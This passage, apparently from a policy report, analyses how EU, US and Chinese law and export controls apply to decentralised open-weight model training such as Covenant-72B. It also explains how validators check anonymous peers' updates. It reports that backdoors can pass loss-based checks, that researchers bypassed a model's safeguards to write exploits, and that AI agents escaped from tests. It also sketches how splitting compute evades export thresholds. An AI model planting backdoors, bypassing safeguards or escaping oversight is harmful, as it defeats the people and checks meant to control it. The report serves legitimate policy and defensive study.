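The exemption also favours developers who give up the most control over their models. If Pluralis trained a model above $10^{23}$ FLOP and kept the first and last stages private, it would have to provide the full set of documents once it offered the model in the EU. A company that released everything would have to provide fewer documents, unless its model posed systemic risk, in which case the exemption would not apply.

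### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who alters another party's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the alteration took more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that would be

$$\frac{4.8 \times 10^{23}}{3} = 1.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

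or about 370 billion tokens of further training. Even then, the new provider would have to document only its own changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high bar as a way to spare most developers who build on existing models.

The computing test also exempts most people who remove safeguards, because that kind of fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the computing the test requires. Someone who removed Covenant-72B's safeguards and republished the model would almost certainly have no provider obligations under the Act, although knowingly helping a criminal could still be an offence under other law.

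For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights. Contributors to INTELLECT-2 did about four-fifths of the computing for its reinforcement learning by generating answers, and a provider could argue that this work contributed only indirectly. If the Commission agreed, a network could do a great deal of post-training before it reached the one-third threshold.

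A series of smaller changes could also escape the test. Suppose that twelve groups improve Covenant-72B in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the total compute so far. The result would have used

$$4.8 \times 10^{23} \times 1.3^{12} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The Act would presume systemic risk, but none of the twelve groups would have passed the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat the last group as the provider, since the threshold is only indicative, but that group would have had little warning.

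### Covenant-72B after August 2026

Covenant-72B is a fairly easy case under these rules. Its training run used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is nearly five times the general-purpose threshold and about 1/21 of the systemic-risk threshold. Covenant AI is the provider because it coordinated the run and published the weights under its own name. The run also earned tokens, which makes it look like a commercial activity. The Apache licence allows everything the exemption requires, so Covenant AI needs only a copyright policy and a training summary, as long as it charges nothing for access and explains how to use the model. Its departure from Bittensor does not change its status as provider or its obligations.

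Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict or recall the model (though not the copies that others already hold). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The AI Omnibus, a recent law that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change these powers. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Covenant AI does not qualify for this delay because it began training only in September 2025.

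The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January, and had so far only sent requests for information. OpenAI is clearly the provider of ChatGPT, and Anthropic of Claude, so those cases are unlikely to settle how the definition of a provider applies to a network.

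### American law starts higher

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to far larger models. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the text reproduced by the legal website CounselStack. Fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

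New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must also register and publish a safety framework. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and requires outside audits.

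These definitions fit a company better than a network. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the $10^{26}$ operations. The organiser of an open run could say that the peers used them, and each peer could say that it used only a small share. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* partly addresses this by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", whereas California's list of definitions omits the word "person". Peers who follow one protocol and merge their updates every 20 minutes look like such a group, although they may never communicate in any other way and each may take part only for the payment.

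Even if New York won that argument, it could do little to a group without much revenue. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act either, though they keep their rights under other laws.

No federal law in force imposes comparable duties. A White House policy framework of March 2026 creates no obligations and overrides no state law, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The main proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover any "entity" that trains a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, but does not define the term. Its stricter duties would begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and an organiser whose participants buy their own chips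 might never spend that much. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose** | $10^{23}$ | In force; fines possible since August | 4.8 times over |
| **EU AI Act, systemic risk** | $10^{25}$ | In force; fines possible since August | 21 times short |
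| **California SB 53** | $10^{26}$ | In force | 210 times short |
| **New York RAISE Act** | $10^{26}$ | Starts 1 January 2027 | 210 times short |
| **FRONTIER Act** | $10^{26}$ | Bill | 210 times short |

At its 2025 speed, Covenant-72B's network would need about 47 years to reach the American threshold, but better training methods could make a model dangerous long before then. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation.

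### Removing the named publisher

Who is legally responsible for Covenant-72B under EU law depends on facts that could be different for another training run. Suppose Covenant AI had kept the weights private and an anonymous peer had uploaded them. To count as a provider, someone must both develop a model and place it on the market. Covenant AI would only have developed the model, while the peer would have placed it on the market after contributing a small part of the training. The peer might also have left no traceable name.

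The Commission could argue that Covenant AI had already placed the model on the market by sending it to peers in the EU. The guidelines count copying a model onto a customer's own machines as placing it on the market, but peers are not customers, and the Act excludes models still in development. When AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By the same reasoning, the rules might apply to a leaked model, though some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

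If token holders launched the run by vote and no company organised it, the provider might be the collaborative itself, since the Act covers any "other body" that develops a model. But the Commission would need an address for its requests and somebody with assets to pay a fine, and a group organised through software may have neither.

If the participants were also unpaid volunteers who gave the model away, there might be no commercial activity. In that case nobody would have placed the model on the market, and it would have no provider, however much computing went into it. CrowdGPT is the closest existing project to this, but its model has only 657 million parameters and would have to be trained on about 25 trillion tokens to reach $10^{23}$ FLOP.

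The hardest case is Long's Protocol Model, whose weights stay split among the participants. If people used such a model through the network, each participant would supply only a fragment of it. The only remaining candidate for legal responsibility would be a company that built the model into a product for sale in the EU. The law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) explains that such a company becomes the model's provider if the original developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If there is no developer to do so, the company would still have whatever duties the Act places on its product, but the guidelines do not settle whether it would also be responsible for the model.

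### Tornado Cash and other decentralised software

Courts have not yet ruled on a model without a publisher, but they have dealt with financial software that nobody controls. The best-known example is Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools deposits so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. Thieves used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In 2020 more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure after which nobody could ever change the core programs.

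In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US federal appeals court held that the Treasury exceeded its powers when it sanctioned those unchangeable programs. The statute lets the government block property, and the judges reasoned that something nobody can own or control is not property.

The developers of Tornado Cash fared worse. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering. It rejected the defence that the software ran by itself, because Pertsev and the other developers had chosen how it would work. Pertsev appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Prosecutors had stressed that the founders ran the website most customers used to reach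 the software, and profited from it.

Applied to AI training, these cases suggest that an agency could be unable to act against a finished open model, while the people who organised and profited from the training run remain liable. Writing the code alone carries less legal risk. In 2023 a New York judge dismissed a lawsuit against the makers of Uniswap, a decentralised exchange, over fraudulent tokens that strangers had sold there. The judge compared the claim to blaming the maker of a self-driving car when a buyer uses it to rob a bank.

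Token holders may be more exposed to legal liability than they expect. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated Ooki DAO, a trading project that its token holders governed by vote, as an unincorporated association that the government could sue. In a 2024 case about Lido DAO, another California judge let investors' claims go ahead on the theory that the project was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for the partnership's debts. Holders of Bittensor's TAO have no vote on the blockchain, so they look less like partners. Bittensor's plan to let large subnet owners and validators block changes would give those people more control and, on this reasoning, more liability.

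The analogy has limits. Money transmitters need licences and money laundering is a crime, whereas none of the AI laws discussed here requires a licence to publish a model's weights. Storm could also see reports that stolen funds were passing through Tornado Cash while he was still running its website. Someone who publishes weights usually cannot see what others do with them, which makes knowledge and intent harder to prove. The rulings are also weak precedents for AI. *Van Loon* depended on the meaning of "property" in one statute, nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, and the Lido decision only allowed a case to continue.

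A network can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming a company or foundation as the provider before training starts. The AI Act allows this, because a provider may have others develop the model and need not own any of the chips. The named body would need enough control over the training run to carry out its duties, including the power to decide when and under what licence to release the weights. It would also need enough money to pay a fine.

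## Applying export controls and sanctions to participants

A company that agrees to be a model's provider also has to consider who its participants are and where they live. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, largely to slow AI development in China, and its sanctions forbid payments to certain countries, companies and people. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls, and the Treasury runs the sanctions. Both depend on businesses being able to find out whom they are dealing with.

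A government can try to separately control chips, remote use of chips, model weights, technical know-how and payments. Different laws apply to each, and a permissionless network's exposure to those laws also varies.

### Chips

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip can do per second with the number of bits in each. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and its newer B200 about 36,000. Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse a licence to export either chip to China.

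The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the presumption of refusal for the H200 and weaker chips. BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B200 is too powerful to qualify, so the presumption still applies to it. The presumption also covers exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

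US export licences for H200 chips sold to China require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A Chinese data centre that lent licensed H200s to an open training run might break these conditions, because it would not know who else was taking part or who would receive the results.

In the Institute for Security and Technology memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that American officials can enforce such conditions once the chips are in China. So far there has been little to enforce. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero in August 2026.

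A training network doesn't sell or ship chips, so admitting a peer does not by itself break a chip rule. But General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the export regulations, forbids using, financing or servicing a controlled item knowing that it was exported illegally. An organiser who knowingly paid for work done on smuggled chips could violate that rule. Chinese-made chips can carry legal risk too. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risks violating American export controls (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

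The Chip Security Act would make smuggled chips easier to find by requiring chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and report suspected diversion. Congress was still considering the bill in early December 2026, but Nvidia had just said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

### Renting chips in another country

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in data centres elsewhere. BIS stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power was not an export. Tang and Tran called cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

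A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that path. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in or owned from certain countries. These are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau. A supplier who is aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing it. If a data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

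National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre if the operator starts renting them to restricted companies. Operators already serving such companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

With B200s, the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333.3,$$

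so it takes 334 chips to exceed it. Covenant-72B had room for 20 peers with eight chips each, or 5.76 million TPP, less than half the limit. A run with 42 such peers would exceed it if all their chips counted together.

BIS might count the computing power of all the peers in a training network together, as it does for "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link between the facilities is enough. Peers who exchange updates every 20 minutes and end each round with the same weights come close to that description, though they have different owners and some of their machines may not be in anything BIS would call a data centre.

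Even so, the rule fits an open network badly, because it is designed for restricted companies that receive computing power, whereas a peer supplies it. The rule would apply most directly to a run that a Chinese company organised using chips in foreign data centres. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers also need a licence when the remote access is used to train models for restricted companies. Because anyone, including those companies, can download an open-weight model, a large enough run in foreign data centres might fall under the rule even with no Chinese participants. How BIS would treat such a run is unsettled.

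The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese organiser could therefore attract American peers with hundreds of B200s without triggering it. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by giving BIS explicit power over remote use. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, by the bill's sponsor, Lawler, defines remote access to include even negligent access by a foreign person through a network connection.

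The missing law also weakens the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and then acted without it. A data centre could challenge the rule on that ground. BIS maintains that it has the authority, and that a 2023 control already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

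### Weights and know-how

The United States briefly had an export control specifically on model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but not open-weight ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the weights control. The control would not have covered Covenant-72B anyway once Covenant AI published the weights.

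General export law still applies to weights before they are published. BIS counts making software available for download abroad as an export (The Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Information freely available to the public is mostly exempt, but the peers in a DiLoCo run receive each new set of weights before anyone else. An American organiser that sends those weights to a peer in China is probably exporting them. With no control specific to weights, the organiser would normally need a licence only if the recipient was on a government blacklist or had a forbidden purpose, such as military intelligence. It would almost certainly need one to send them to a country under a near-total embargo, such as North Korea.

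Agora reduces this exposure because each contributor receives only part of the model. Immediately publishing every intermediate version would also reduce the exposure, but it would give everyone those versions.

Know-how is harder to control because the networks publish most of it. The papers explaining DiLoCo and SparseLoCo are public, and an export rule can do little about them. But an American engineer who helps a restricted company get its cluster working with the training software may be exporting unpublished technology. The November rule covers technology associated with advanced chips, not training methods in general, so whether it applies would depend on what the engineer explained and to whom.

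### The order to Anthropic

The US government has some power over models even without a standing rule on weights. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

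Fable and Mythos were versions of one system. Fable had more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to selected organisations. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let them search software for flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that most of its other models could have found the same flaw and called the order disproportionate, but it complied that day. It could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

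Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a power to tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach a hostile country's military intelligence. Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export.

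On 26 June the department let certain trusted organisations use Mythos again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026) adds that Anthropic blocked most uses of Amazon's workaround, promised the government earlier access to new models that could affect national security, and offered to share information about misuse.

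The order worked because Anthropic was a known company and its customers used the models on servers it controlled. A similar order to Pluralis could be nearly as effective, as long as the company keeps the first and last stages of its model. Covenant AI could stop an official run if ordered to, but it could not withdraw weights that peers already had. Either company would have trouble obeying an order that covered only foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign even though they had accounts, and Covenant-72B had only its peers' blockchain IDs.

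### China's draft controls

China may also restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

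The exemption covers the models that training networks use most, those whose weights are already public. INTELLECT-2 started from one such Chinese model, QwQ-32B, and similar projects could presumably continue to do the same. Access to new Chinese models would be less certain, since they would still need a licence, even under the simplified process. A Chinese peer's updates to an unfinished model are not public, so sending them abroad could count as an export if the technology is on the final list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until that list takes effect.

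### Paying participants in tokens

American sanctions apply equally to payments in tokens and in dollars. They forbid Americans to deal with listed people and companies, and with almost anyone in a few countries, such as North Korea. China is not one of those countries, so paying an ordinary company there for computing work is usually legal. A company can owe a civil penalty for a forbidden payment even if it did not know whom it was paying, so sanctions are a greater risk for an anonymous network than export rules that depend on what the company knew.

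It is less clear who makes the payment. Bittensor's software paid Covenant-72B's peers automatically, but the validator's scores determined their shares. If the validator's operator was American, the Treasury could argue that the operator had provided or arranged the payment. The court ruling that protected Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs from sanctions would be of limited help, because Bittensor's keyholders can change its software.

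An operator can at least compare participants' wallet addresses with those on the Treasury's sanctions list. This takes little effort and catches anyone using a listed address, but a sanctioned participant can create a new wallet in minutes. The exchange where participants sell their tokens for ordinary money is better placed to learn who they are, if it checks its customers' identities, although the network has already paid them by then.

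### A Chinese peer with eight B200s

Suppose a company in Shenzhen that is not on any American blacklist joins a run like Covenant-72B. It contributes the expected eight B200s, downloads the weights after every round and earns tokens. Whether anyone has broken a chip rule depends mostly on where the chips are.

| Location of the chips | Possible breach | By whom | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|
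| **China** | Export without a licence | Whoever shipped or diverted the chips; the peer, if it knew | The peer, its supplier, perhaps Nvidia |
| **Malaysia, rented** | Import of new chips without a licence | The supplier or data centre | The supplier and data centre |
| **United States, rented** | None from the rental itself | Nobody | The data centre |

Chips in China are the most suspicious, because BIS would probably refuse to license them. The organiser would have little evidence that a peer's chips were there. Covenant-72B's validator judged the updates that peers sent, which could show that a peer was fast but not what hardware it had or where. Cloudflare would have had an account name and some connection records. Nvidia's tracking software can show roughly which country a B200 is in. According to Tang and Tran, Nvidia says the software does not let the company disable a chip.

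Renting eight B200s in Malaysia is a closer case. They come to 288,000 TPP, or 2.4 per cent of the remote-access threshold, so the rental alone would not trigger the November rule, but it would count towards the total if the data centre also served other restricted companies. The same rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A data centre that took delivery after 19 November without the necessary licence would have a compliance problem regardless of who rented the chips.

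The peer may also have hidden its nationality by renting through an intermediary. Tang and Tran cite reports of Chinese-linked customers doing this with cloud companies. In that case even the data centre might not know the peer's nationality, though BIS would still expect it to have asked who owned the intermediary.

If the peer is in North Korea, the location of the chips matters much less, because an American organiser would be exporting software to an embargoed country and might also be paying someone there. This is a far more serious legal problem, but it is no easier to notice, because the organiser would still see only an ID, a storage address and a stream of useful updates.

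### Terms of service and actual checks

The simplest precaution is a clause in the terms of service that bars people in restricted countries. The clause is useful only if the network has some point at which it can enforce it. Covenant-72B had no such point at registration. A participant who broke such a clause could have kept earning tokens as long as the validator scored their updates well.

Pluralis was better placed to exclude participants by country. Its Authorizer already screened machines, and the company recorded applicants' internet addresses, so it could have rejected addresses from particular countries without redesigning anything. However, the checks that Avraham and colleagues describe concern the machine and don't establish the applicant's nationality. An applicant could also route the connection through another country for a few dollars a month.

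Stronger enforcement requires the organiser to approve every contributor, as in Prime Intellect's whitelisted run. The organiser can then ask for company documents, find out who owns the business and check where its chips are before training starts. Doing the same for a permissionless run would mean giving up at least part of what makes it permissionless.

A clause banning participants from a country gives an organiser little protection if it isn't enforced. An organiser that ignores hundreds of connections from that country will find it hard to claim ignorance, because the export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Blocking IP addresses that are obviously from the country and screening wallets would not stop a determined participant, but would give the organiser evidence that it had tried to enforce the ban.

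### Whether pooling weaker chips defeats the controls

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on the best chips to stay relevant for the foreseeable future, even though a Chinese developer could pool many weaker chips over the internet. They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use their chips but does not reduce the amount of computing a model needs. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that people in a training network develop.

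Pooling weaker chips is feasible for small runs. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 364 H200s match the 160 B200s that the Covenant-72B run could accommodate. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, is a sixth as powerful as an H200, so about 2,200 H20s would also match them. A large Chinese company could gather that many without help from strangers.

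Matching a frontier data centre would take far more chips. The largest one in late 2025 had the equivalent of up to 314,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. That equals almost 1.9 million H20s, before allowing for slow connections. Pooling chips does not create computing power, so a control that reduces the total supply still has an effect. The US government has been inconsistent about restricting that supply. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that the January 2026 change could let China buy nearly a million H200s, about 2,700 times the number needed to match Covenant-72B's hardware.

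Pooling is a greater threat to rules that count chips site by site. Tang and Tran report experts' concern that a developer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, which would force regulators to set the threshold ten times lower. Suppose that a restricted company rented 333 B200s in each of ten foreign data centres, just below the November limit. If each chip worked as fast as Covenant-72B's did, at about $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take

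$$\frac{10^{25}}{3{,}330 \times (5 \times 10^{14})} \approx 6 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about ten weeks. That is large enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. A run the size of Grok 4's would take nine and a half years. BIS's rule on linked data centres is meant to prevent this kind of splitting, but it works only if a supplier or operator finds out that the ten customers are really one.

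Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover the networking equipment inside a machine and the speed at which chips read their memory (memory bandwidth). Pooling machines over the internet cannot make up for a shortage of either, because each peer still needs fast hardware for its own share of the work. The January 2026 rule already includes a limit on memory bandwidth.

On present evidence, Kryś and colleagues are right about frontier models. Their argument is weaker for misuse, because a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability. Controls on participants do even less to keep an openly released model out of a country, since the company in Shenzhen could download Covenant-72B without contributing any chips.

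## Checking contributions from unknown participants

An organiser who cannot find out who the participants are can still check what they send. An unknown participant can harm a shared run in four main ways:

- claim rewards without doing the work
- copy another peer's update, or submit the same update under several IDs
- make the model worse, deliberately or through faulty equipment
- plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger

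Damage to the model usually makes it worse at predicting text, which raises the training loss. The other three may not raise it. A copied update lowers the loss as much as the original does, so it harms whoever pays for it rather than the model. A backdoor can leave the loss almost unchanged because ordinary text does not contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that standard evaluations of a finished model can miss a backdoor for the same reason. A validator that checks only the loss would therefore catch broken updates but miss copies and backdoors.

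### How Gauntlet scores an update

In Gauntlet, the scoring system for Covenant-72B, the validator measures whether a peer's update helped the model. This does not establish whether the peer ran the prescribed program. In the 2025 paper on Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues explain that they wanted peers to compete by improving on the standard program, for instance by processing more text in the same time. The paper gives Gauntlet's formulas, and the Covenant-72B run followed the same steps.

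The validator first runs quick checks on every peer, confirming that its update arrived within a short time window and has the right format. Each peer also sends a tiny sample of its weights, which the validator compares with its own copy to estimate how far the peer has drifted. In the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, a peer failed if it was more than about three updates out of step. Each failure cut the peer's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row would leave about 24 per cent of it.

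The validator then tests some of the updates on the model itself. It measures the loss on a small sample of text, applies one peer's update, and measures again:

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the shared weights, $\Delta_p$ the update from peer $p$, $\beta$ a small step size and $D$ the sample of text. A positive score means the update helped. If the loss starts at 2.500, an update that lowers it to 2.490 scores 0.010, and a faulty update that raises it to 2.530 scores −0.030.

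To catch copying, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of the training text. An update should improve the model more on the text the peer trained on than on other text. A copied update lacks this advantage because somebody else trained it on a different portion. The validator therefore calculates the LossScore on both the peer's assigned text and randomly chosen text. It records +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it did not, and keeps a running average. The average approaches 1 for a peer that does its assigned work and stays near 0 for a copier.

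LossScores vary a lot from round to round, even when a peer's behavior doesn't change. The validator therefore uses them only to rank the peers it has just tested. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which builds a more stable rating over many rounds. A peer's final score is its OpenSkill rating multiplied by its running average.

Suppose that the validator has tested three peers ten times each. The running average starts at zero, and each new result counts for 10 per cent of it. A peer that passes the assigned-text test every time then has an average of $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. The other figures are invented too:

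| Peer | LossScore, random text | LossScore, assigned text | Running average | Rating | Final score | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast and honest** | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.65 | 30 | 19.5 | 90% |
| **Slow and honest** | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.65 | 10 | 6.5 | 10% |
| **Copier** | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The copier earns nothing, although its updates are as useful as the fast peer's. Gauntlet squares the scores before dividing the rewards, so the fast peer, which scores three times as high as the slow one, earns nine times as much.

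The last step limits how much any one update can change the model. Without this limit, a peer could outweigh everyone else by submitting an update with enormous numbers. If four updates had sizes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, the largest would make up 97 per cent of the total. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to the median size, which would reduce the largest update in this example to about a quarter of the total but would not improve its content.

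### What Gauntlet can miss

Testing updates takes computing power, so the validator tests only some of them. In the earlier run, it tested five peers per round while 15 updates entered the model, so at least ten updates went in each round without anyone measuring their effect on the loss that round. The peers that submitted them had qualified through earlier results.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer may still do something malicious that the scores do not detect, or send a single damaging update before the validator can lower its rating. In their simulations, the ratings favoured a peer that processed twice as much text and penalised one that had fallen three rounds behind. The simulations did not include a backdoor, and a backdoor that barely changes the loss would probably pass.

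In an average round of Covenant-72B, the validator accepted 16.9 of 24.4 updates. The limit of 20 accepted updates per round would have excluded at least 4.4 of the other 7.5 even if every submission had been perfect. According to Lidin and colleagues, the remaining three or so include peers that failed a quick check, sent poor updates or seemed to be copying. A slow connection or an out-of-date copy of the model could explain many of these failures, so the number of excluded updates is not a count of attackers. It also leaves out any attacker whose updates the validator accepted.

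### Repeating the work

The most direct way to check a computation is to repeat it. Repeating every computation in a training network would use at least half the chips. Checking a random sample takes less computation, but some attacks can ruin a model within a few steps, before random checks detect them.

Two honest participants can also get different answers from the same calculation. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips use different orders. The discrepancies grow over millions of operations.

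Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, address both problems. Their software library forces every chip to do its arithmetic in the same order, so that honest machines produce identical results. This made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take about 60 per cent longer. Two or more providers then do the same job. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

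1. Each provider sends short fingerprints of the model as it stood at several points during training.
2. The referee finds the first point at which the fingerprints differ. The providers rerun the stretch just before it, with more closely spaced fingerprints, until the dispute comes down to a single training step.
3. The providers send fingerprints for each operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation where they had the same inputs but got different outputs.
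4. The referee does that one operation itself and rejects the provider whose output was wrong.

With 20 fingerprints at each level, the providers rerun less than 6 per cent of the training. The referee uses about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one provider is honest. That condition can fail in a permissionless network, because one person can register two IDs and submit the same false answer under both, so that no dispute arises. With two providers, each taking 60 per cent longer, Verde also uses 3.2 times as much computing as one provider working normally.

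A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a second provider. The provider would attach a short mathematical proof that it had run the program correctly, and anyone could check that proof. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving one training step took about 15 minutes.

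### Fingerprints of generated text

Checking takes much less computation when contributors generate text, as they did for INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect used a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The model's last layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers for each token. The contributor records the 128 largest after every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. A validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers.

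Checking can be up to 100 times faster than writing, because the validator can process all the words at once, while the contributor had to generate them one at a time. The comparison allows for small rounding differences, so the machines do not have to match exactly. In the main tests, TOPLOC caught every use of a different model, an altered prompt or lower numerical precision, and raised no false alarms. Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to a model's weights to be much harder to detect.

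The fingerprints also do not prove that the specified model generated the text. A contributor could generate the text with a model that needs less compute and use the specified model only to produce the fingerprints. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked whether the specified model would plausibly have generated the text. They assigned the problems so that contributors could not pick easy ones, and they rejected answers that stopped suspiciously early. Validators checked a random part of the submitted work, usually within a minute.

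TOPLOC works for written answers. It cannot verify the weight updates that peers exchange in a pre-training run like Covenant-72B.

### Deposits and penalties

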